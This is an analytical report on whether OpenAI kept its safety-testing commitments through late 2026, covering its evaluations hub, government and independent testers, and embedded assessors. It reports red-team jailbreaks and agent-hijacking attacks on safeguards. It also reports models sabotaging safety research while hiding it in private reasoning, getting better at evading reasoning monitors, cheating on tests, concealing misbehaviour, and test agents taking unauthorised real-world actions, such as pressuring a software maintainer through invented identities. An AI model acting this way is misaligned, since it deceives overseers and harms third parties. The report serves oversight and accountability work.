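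The date on the page may not be reliable. Reports from launch day called the first family of tests "harmful content", as did 이 (2025) in *Safety evaluations hub*, a set of seminar slides from 20 May. A copy of the page marked "Last updated: May 14, 2025" calls the same tests "disallowed content". If the copy is accurate, OpenAI changed the label after launch without updating the date. The change would be trivial, but it would mean that readers can't rely on the date to tell whether the page has changed.

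It is unclear which models OpenAI added to the hub after May 2025, whether GPT-5 or any later model is missing, and when the company last updated the page. In an October 2025 document about protecting users, OpenAI still listed the hub among its safety measures.

By 2026 OpenAI was promoting its deployment safety site, where it keeps its system cards. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a link on OpenAI's main safety page to "explore the deployment safety hub" in June and August, and found it still there in early September. The recorded passages don't mention the evaluations hub, though an unchanged part of the page could have linked to it.

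The deployment safety site has taken over much of the hub's purpose. OpenAI describes it as a place to share "how deployed models perform in evaluations", and has published several comparisons of the kind the hub was meant to provide. An October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's card, for example, compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October. In August 2026 OpenAI published a separate card for an update to GPT-5.6, distinguishing the new versions from the July versions some users still had. In late November 2026 the site's front page listed further cards for October updates to GPT-6 models, but did not mention the hub or describe the site as its replacement.

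If OpenAI has quietly moved from the hub to system cards, readers get more detail but have a harder time comparing models. On the hub, they could choose a test and see many models' results side by side. To follow the same test through a year of system cards, they have to collect the numbers themselves and check whether OpenAI has changed the test or the scoring.

### What a good score leaves out

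OpenAI was open about the hub's limits. It described the results as a "subset" of its safety evaluations and a "snapshot", and told readers to consider them alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments.

The hub's largest omission was severe risk, as it had no results for the Preparedness Framework's three Tracked Categories. Some of its tests involved requests for illicit advice, but they measured whether the model gave an unsafe answer, not whether it had the knowledge to do so. So a model could score 1.00 for refusing harmful requests and still have High capability in biology.

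A test also can't show which models are safer when most of them score 0.99, a problem known as saturation. In August 2025 OpenAI said its standard test of harmful requests no longer gave a useful signal, and that it planned to stop publishing the results and use Production Benchmarks instead. Dropping a test that nearly every model passes is sensible, but it ends a series of results that readers could follow over time.

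OpenAI said in its preview card for GPT-5.6 that it had built the replacement benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. It also ran the tests without the additional safeguards that its products use. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT will give an unsafe answer.

OpenAI also chose the tests, ran them and marked the answers. As with the system cards, outsiders can repeat only the public tests, which here are SimpleQA and StrongReject. At launch, OpenAI had not published PersonQA or the details of the harmful-content tests, as 이 noted. Asked whether it would release its evaluations, OpenAI said, according to the summary in the slides, that the hub was for sharing results but that more would become public over time.

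The security company Gray Swan now offers an outside alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models from OpenAI and its competitors. Gray Swan writes and runs the tests itself, and they include attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. It keeps its questions private too, so readers still have to trust the tester. But it isn't evaluating its own models, and it publishes results for competing companies on the same tests.

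A fixed list of questions also can't cover problems that nobody has thought to ask about, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI has since broadened its tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers images, simulated conversations about mental health, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, presents fixed tests as a way of measuring known risks, alongside monitoring and adversarial audits. It also discusses whether test results hold in real use and what happens when models recognise that they are being tested.

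### How the promise scores

OpenAI had said it would communicate more about model updates, but it hadn't promised to publish a page of test scores, so launching the hub doesn't count as keeping a promise. At launch, OpenAI committed to keeping the page current. It revised the page at least once, which meets the loosest reading of that commitment. A stricter reading would require it to add each major model. There isn't enough evidence to say that it did, so the commitment should count as unproven on that reading.

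Maintaining the page took OpenAI little work beyond what it did for its system cards, and a poor result didn't necessarily delay a product. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It did accept some embarrassment, because the hub showed at launch that one of its models had answered 86% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly.

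## Pre-release access for US and UK government testers

OpenAI wrote, ran and marked most of the tests in its system cards and on its hub, but it also agreed to let two government agencies test its models. These were CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. At least one of them tested o1, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before release, and UK AISI spent about three months attacking the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Neither agency could stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI had found ways around its cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing.

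### What the agreement covered

The August 2024 memorandum covered joint research and access to OpenAI's major new models. NIST announced that the two sides would study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give OpenAI feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Sam Altman described the deal more broadly, as "pre-release testing of our future models", in a statement quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

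The memorandum wasn't binding and didn't define a "major" model, so OpenAI could largely decide which models to hand over, and the institute couldn't use the memorandum to delay a launch.

OpenAI has a separate voluntary agreement with UK AISI. By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models from AI companies, and that April it announced that it would test models jointly with the US institute.

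### The joint evaluation of o1

The first joint test of an OpenAI model was of o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024. Before the release, the two institutes had access for "a limited period" and gave OpenAI their findings. They published a summary and a longer technical report 13 days after the release. According to the summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes examined three domains: cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development.

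The testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it multi-step tasks to complete with software tools, and had scientists probe it by hand. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The institutes compared o1 with four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

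| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

o1 was mostly no more capable than models people could already use, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could. In biology, the US institute found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when it had access to bioinformatics tools. UK AISI also tested o1 in biology but didn't publish its findings.

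OpenAI's o1 was ten points ahead in the American cyber test and ten points behind in the British one. The institutes used different challenges, and on a set of 40, ten points is only four challenges. They warned that smaller differences could fall within the margin of error.

The testers also warned that their results might understate o1's abilities. The version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their software to help it recover from errors. A version that used tools better might have scored higher, and NIST made no claims about other versions of o1. The testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They compared o1's performance with that of other models but did not determine whether it was safe to release.

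Even so, this is the clearest case of OpenAI doing what it agreed to do. Within about three months of signing the memorandum, it gave the US institute access to a major model before release, and the institute confirmed this in its own publication, with numbers.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of a product, ChatGPT Agent, rather than the abilities of a model. ChatGPT Agent can browse websites and operate a computer for its user, so an attacker who takes control of it could do a lot of damage. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after OpenAI released it.

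OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. In certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a technique for making an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

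CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI's engineers underestimated the problem at first. The article is probably mistaken, because the OpenAI post it was reporting on says CAISI underestimated it.

The test made the product safer, and OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, within a day. But it is weak evidence about pre-release access, because CAISI found the flaws in a product that people were already using. It is an example of the post-release access that the memorandum also covers.

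### Three months of attacks on the biological safeguards

UK AISI started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about two months before the launch of ChatGPT Agent and three months before GPT-5. OpenAI gave it much more than a customer would get:

- prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
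- the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for dangerous content

OpenAI also turned off some protections during the tests, including its system for banning accounts. This let UK AISI examine one layer at a time. If OpenAI had banned the testers after their first few attempts, they would have learned little about the other layers.

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI closed gaps that let harmful content into or out of the product without triggering moderation, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also used the jailbreaks UK AISI found to measure and improve its monitors.

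According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, testers could still find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took longer, required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

The evidence supports OpenAI's argument that ongoing work of this kind can achieve more than a single test before launch. The o1 evaluation produced useful measurements but no publicly known changes to the model, while the biological tests led to fixes before two major releases. UK AISI published its own post about the work in September 2025, the day after OpenAI did, but the most detailed account of what changed comes from OpenAI.

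### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

By 2026 the agencies were testing much more capable models. The table lists the known tests that took place before a release.

| Model | Agency | Length of testing | Agency's own publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | US institute and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Joint report, 13 days after release |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (biological safeguards) | UK AISI | May to August 2025 | Post, September 2025 |
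| GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI | Not stated | UK AISI's post on cyber abilities; apparently none from CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Not stated | No post devoted to the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | "Limited amount" of time | Post on one set of tests, 25 days after release |

**GPT-5.5** had the most complete government testing of the three. Both agencies received a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another that refused fewer requests. CAISI found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that CAISI's experts saw a marginal improvement in cybersecurity over GPT-5.3-Codex.

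UK AISI's results were more worrying. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defences, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could break into a well-protected company's network.

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against use for hacking. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

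OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that confirmation. It had other evidence, since the final safeguards had blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. But UK AISI had found the most serious known weakness and would have been the best judge of the repair.

OpenAI also offers vetted security professionals access to models with fewer cyber safeguards. The agencies' tests of models with reduced refusals are relevant to GPT-5.5's cyber version, but it is unclear whether either tested that version separately.

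GPT-5.6 is the only case in which a government is known to have changed OpenAI's release plans. The company showed the US government the models' abilities before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that, at the government's request, the release began on 26 June 2026 with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation OpenAI had disclosed to the government. OpenAI released the models more widely in July. It argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

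It is unclear whether CAISI ran its own tests of GPT-5.6. UK AISI did, and found that Sol, the strongest of the three models in the family, completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, compared with one of ten previously. That difference shows how much results from ten attempts can vary, but the improvement from two to seven is still large.

UK AISI also studied whether Sol would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no confirmed cases when the model was working normally. When UK AISI placed the model in situations where sabotage had already begun, the model continued it about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not tell the user. UK AISI advised caution about these results, partly because the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

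For the safeguard tests, OpenAI showed UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's reasoning, and live feedback on what its classifiers were flagging. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long hacking tasks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

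The result shows that OpenAI considers a model ready for release when it has dealt with the known jailbreaks, even if government testers expect to find more. It does not prove that GPT-5.6 was unsafe to release, because UK AISI had information that real attackers lack, and OpenAI also bans accounts that trigger too many flags.

On 7 August 2026, after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released Astra 27 days later.

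UK AISI tested Astra before its release. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems more than eight times as long as those Sol could solve, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. The second result gives independent government support to one of OpenAI's most unfavourable findings, that Astra had become harder to monitor.

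However, UK AISI had too little time to complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor when it works as an agent, the setting that matters most for a model with Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, along with UK AISI's statement that it was making no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. On 28 September, UK AISI published a separate evaluation, which found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

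There is less evidence of US testing. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the US government was among Astra's first testers. The claim is plausible, but one blog post is not enough to establish it.

### Releases without a known test

The gaps in the record are harder to interpret. Neither OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the two agencies nor UK AISI's list of publications names a test of GPT-4.5 or GPT-4.1, both of which OpenAI released after signing the memorandum. The company may have decided that GPT-4.1 was not a major new model, since it said the model was not a frontier one. That explanation is weaker for GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI published a full system card.

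Models with no public record of testing may still have been tested. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber and biological abilities for more than a year, but didn't list the models. UK AISI's comparisons show that it tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but not whether it did so before their release. GPT-4o came out three months before the memorandum, so the promise didn't cover its launch.

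### The tests that reached the real internet

Giving testers models with fewer safeguards also has risks. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations.

The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. UK AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

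Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, including the most serious. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run. In the first, it used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the second, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held code meant to exploit a known flaw in software on the simulated network, but the setup didn't work. OpenAI (2026) described both actions in a post on 4 August, the day after UK AISI told it about them.

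Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%, while Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43, or about 21%. These figures come from one unusual test and are weak evidence of how either would behave in ordinary use. In some runs, the prompt also wrongly suggested that the task could not be done within its intended limits. UK AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

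The second incident involved Irregular, a private security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused its tests and notified the people affected. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data. Both incidents were separate from the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month.

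The testers made the main mistakes in both cases, so neither incident counts as a broken promise by OpenAI. But the models OpenAI supplied had reduced safeguards, and it acknowledged that its approach needed improvement. It said it would review how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their limits and decides when to allow internet access. Three days later it promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls.

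UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also published a detailed account of its own failure, which gave readers a reason to trust what it publishes about companies.

### Access without a veto

OpenAI promised this access in advance, and for o1 and GPT-5.5 it clearly gave the US agency what the memorandum described. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, there is good evidence that British testers had early access, but the evidence for US testers is incomplete. No full list of CAISI's tests is public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has kept the promise for every major model.

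The terms were also easier to meet than they sound, because they set no minimum testing period. Readers learn less when testers have only short access, as UK AISI's unfinished work on Astra shows. A fixed minimum would make the promise much more meaningful. So would requiring OpenAI to wait for testers to confirm that it has fixed a serious flaw, a rule that would have applied to GPT-5.5.

Outsiders can confirm more about these tests than about OpenAI's own, but less than one might expect given the agencies' involvement. The o1 report is the only joint publication with results across several domains. For later models, the public relies mostly on summaries in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI has included embarrassing findings in them, such as the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but readers can't tell what it left out. The agencies also sometimes keep results secret for their own reasons, as UK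 AISI did with its biology results for o1.

OpenAI gave up more to provide this access than it did to publish test results. Its engineers spent months responding to UK AISI's attacks, and it showed outsiders safeguards that it normally keeps secret. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 also delayed wider sales by several weeks. That launch is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, though, because OpenAI was responding to a request from its own government and objected to making the arrangement permanent.

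## Access for independent testers outside government

Private organisations have tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, longer than either government agency has. In 2023 OpenAI gave them early versions of a model before release, and by late 2026 it had agreed to let some of them work inside the company. Much of this access went beyond what OpenAI had clearly promised. But OpenAI usually kept the right to approve what testers published, and after Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access", the company's first agreements gave them less than that.

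### What OpenAI promised

In the commitments the White House published in July 2023, OpenAI agreed to draw on "independent domain experts" when red-teaming every major new model within scope. The promise is firm, but it doesn't specify how long the experts have to test, which version of the model they see or whether they may publish, so a few consultants working for a week could satisfy it.

Section 5.2 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is much less firm, because OpenAI decides whether outside evaluation is warranted, "available and feasible". Its similar promise about stress-testing safeguards applies if it deems such tests warranted and high-quality testers are available. OpenAI could therefore release a model without any outside test and break neither promise, unless it had privately concluded that it needed one and could get one, which readers would seldom find out.

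### Early access and the dispute over o3

METR lists nine reports on OpenAI's models that it produced in partnership with the company. The first, in March 2023, covered GPT-4. This early access was good practice, but it doesn't count as a kept promise because it came four months before the White House commitments.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers to pursue unintended goals. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists assessments of twelve OpenAI releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2024, Apollo found that o1 was capable of basic scheming. In February 2026, it found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

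Outside testers did not always get enough time. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR said it had tested them in a relatively short period and had spent longer on o1, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results may have understated what the models could do. It also found that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and warned that testing before release was not enough to manage a model's risks.

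Five days before the launch, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations quicker, and denied that it was compromising on safety. That is a reasonable justification for spending less time on automated tests, but an outside team still needs time to learn how a new model behaves and how to get the best performance from it.

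OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that o3's assessors had received both early versions and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI's answer and METR's complaint could both be true, since OpenAI could have given testers the right versions too late for thorough work.

The short testing period probably broke no written promise. The White House commitments set no minimum length for testing, and version 2 of the framework had replaced version 1 the day before the launch. OpenAI concluded that neither model had reached the High threshold, and section 5.2 did not require it to seek a second opinion.

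### What testers sign

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), organisations testing GPT-5 received early versions of the model and a selection of the company's own results. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it with and without its safeguards, and several groups could read its chain of thought. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on the result. METR accepts free use of the models but not payment.

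Outside advice changed at least one of OpenAI's procedures. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained the model further for misuse to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

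The post also included excerpts from testers' contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and both the output of unreleased models and the contract terms were confidential. A tester who found something alarming before a launch therefore could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both purposes are legitimate, particularly when a tester has seen trade secrets or dangerous biological information. But the excerpts give OpenAI a general right of approval, which is broader than either purpose requires.

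### What METR could conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the best example of how much access OpenAI had come to give testers, and of the considerable uncertainty that can remain even with good access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without refusals, and the model's raw chain of thought, which Apollo could not read when it tested Sol. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot. In that pilot, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

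METR tried to measure Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The attempt largely failed because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

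| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it first appears because some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

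METR also learned of incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had misbehaved and concealed it. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these cases, since the same monitoring might catch worse behaviour. But it warned that fewer visible problems in a future model could mean that the model behaved better or that it had learned to avoid detection. METR said ordinary pre-release testing could not distinguish between the two, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

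OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. It also noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it considered the arrangement an excellent step forward.

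### How far the pre-release tests count as kept promises

OpenAI probably kept the White House commitment on outside experts for most of its major releases. The lists from METR and Apollo are good evidence because they come from the testers. But both organisations assessed GPT-4o only after its text version was public, and neither lists a test of GPT-4.1. Other experts may have tested these models, and the commitment didn't require OpenAI to use an organisation that publishes its findings.

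The promise in Section 5.2 deserves much less weight because OpenAI would find it hard to break. The company often gave more access than either promise required, especially to METR in 2026. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company could reduce that extra access without breaking either promise.

Outside testing placed a moderate burden on OpenAI. Sharing raw reasoning and models without refusals creates security risks, and METR published its findings about Sol's cheating on the day the limited release began. But OpenAI did not have to delay a release until the testers had finished, or change its plans if they found a problem.

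### Assessors inside the company

Pressure for deeper access grew after the Hugging Face break-in, which METR also investigated. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can be dangerous while only the company's staff use it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo had an interest in its conclusion because it hoped to do this kind of work itself, but METR had reached a similar conclusion about Sol.

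On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that the company had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessments. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

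OpenAI named its first four "embedded assessors" on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each plans to do.

| Assessor | Subject | Planned access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Four months, six people |
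| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Not stated |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of model versions, training transcripts and monitoring records | Not stated |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A few models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning and selected tests | Six weeks from early December |

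Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR also intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but that agreement is preliminary. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages of OpenAI's announcement that give the other details of METR's and Goodfire's work.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests some independence.

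OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab and isn't taking payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that Apollo's team will work within OpenAI under "scoped rules of access".

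Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how the two organizations settle disputes. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at the company, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. Assessors can therefore bypass the managers whose work they are checking, though the final decision remains with OpenAI.

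Transluce will write its own report, but OpenAI can see it before publication and request the removal of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee an unredacted version, and publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo plans two public reports. Under its terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

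These rights improve on the terms in the 2025 contract excerpts, which made even the conditions of a test confidential. Readers may still not see all the evidence, but they should learn when OpenAI has withheld something important.

The access is still narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. That could discourage the people most likely to know about an unreported problem from coming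 forward.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has good reasons to start carefully, since outsiders with full access could see customer data and trade secrets. But assessors who need permission to speak to most employees don't have normal employee access, so Altman's promise remains unmet unless OpenAI widens the terms.

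By early December 2026 OpenAI had selected the assessors and agreed at least the initial terms, but the programme's value depends on reports that do not yet exist. Transluce's six-week assessment will run into January, and it plans a broader one in early 2027 but has not finalised the details. OpenAI has already conceded more than in its earlier tests by agreeing to show outsiders unreleased models and records of how it trains them. Mowshowitz, who criticised the limits, gave OpenAI credit for doing so without being forced to.

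### An outside auditor by 31 December

OpenAI has also promised to hire an auditor. The promise comes from a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, which included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

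The company's deadline to hire an auditor has not yet passed. It will be easy to check whether the company meets it if the company names the auditor. However, Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

OpenAI might also argue that it has already done enough, since, according to Mowshowitz, it presented the embedded assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. That would be a generous reading of "hire an external auditor", because METR and Transluce take no payment and each assessor is examining only part of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI would have a stronger case for calling the promise kept if, by 31 December, it had a named auditor under contract to check its safety controls as a whole, with the right to publish the findings.

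## Treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology

OpenAI's central promise in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is to safeguard a dangerous model before releasing it, which is harder than publishing test results or letting outsiders test its models. It first had to act on that promise in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse at launch, and outsiders had already tried to break them. But it published almost nothing to show that it had also met the framework's security requirements.

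### What the rating meant

ChatGPT Agent belonged to the same family as o3 and combined the earlier products Deep Research and Operator. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it could research a question in many steps, operate a web browser, run code, and read a user's files and email through connected applications. For someone seeking dangerous biological knowledge, the main difference from o3 was that it could find and assemble scattered information with little supervision.

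Under the framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so help that a 2021 search engine could have given doesn't count. The rating requires security controls as well as safeguards against misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without those safeguards.

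OpenAI had announced its preparations a month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025). The company said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level and would not release one until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It acknowledged that this could mean delaying a release, limiting who could use a model or turning off features, even if users were disappointed. It also listed most of the safeguards it would later use for ChatGPT Agent and said it had already introduced early versions with o3.

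On the same day, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that catching 99% of harmful uses would not be enough and that "we basically need, like, near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). ChatGPT Agent came out 29 days later.

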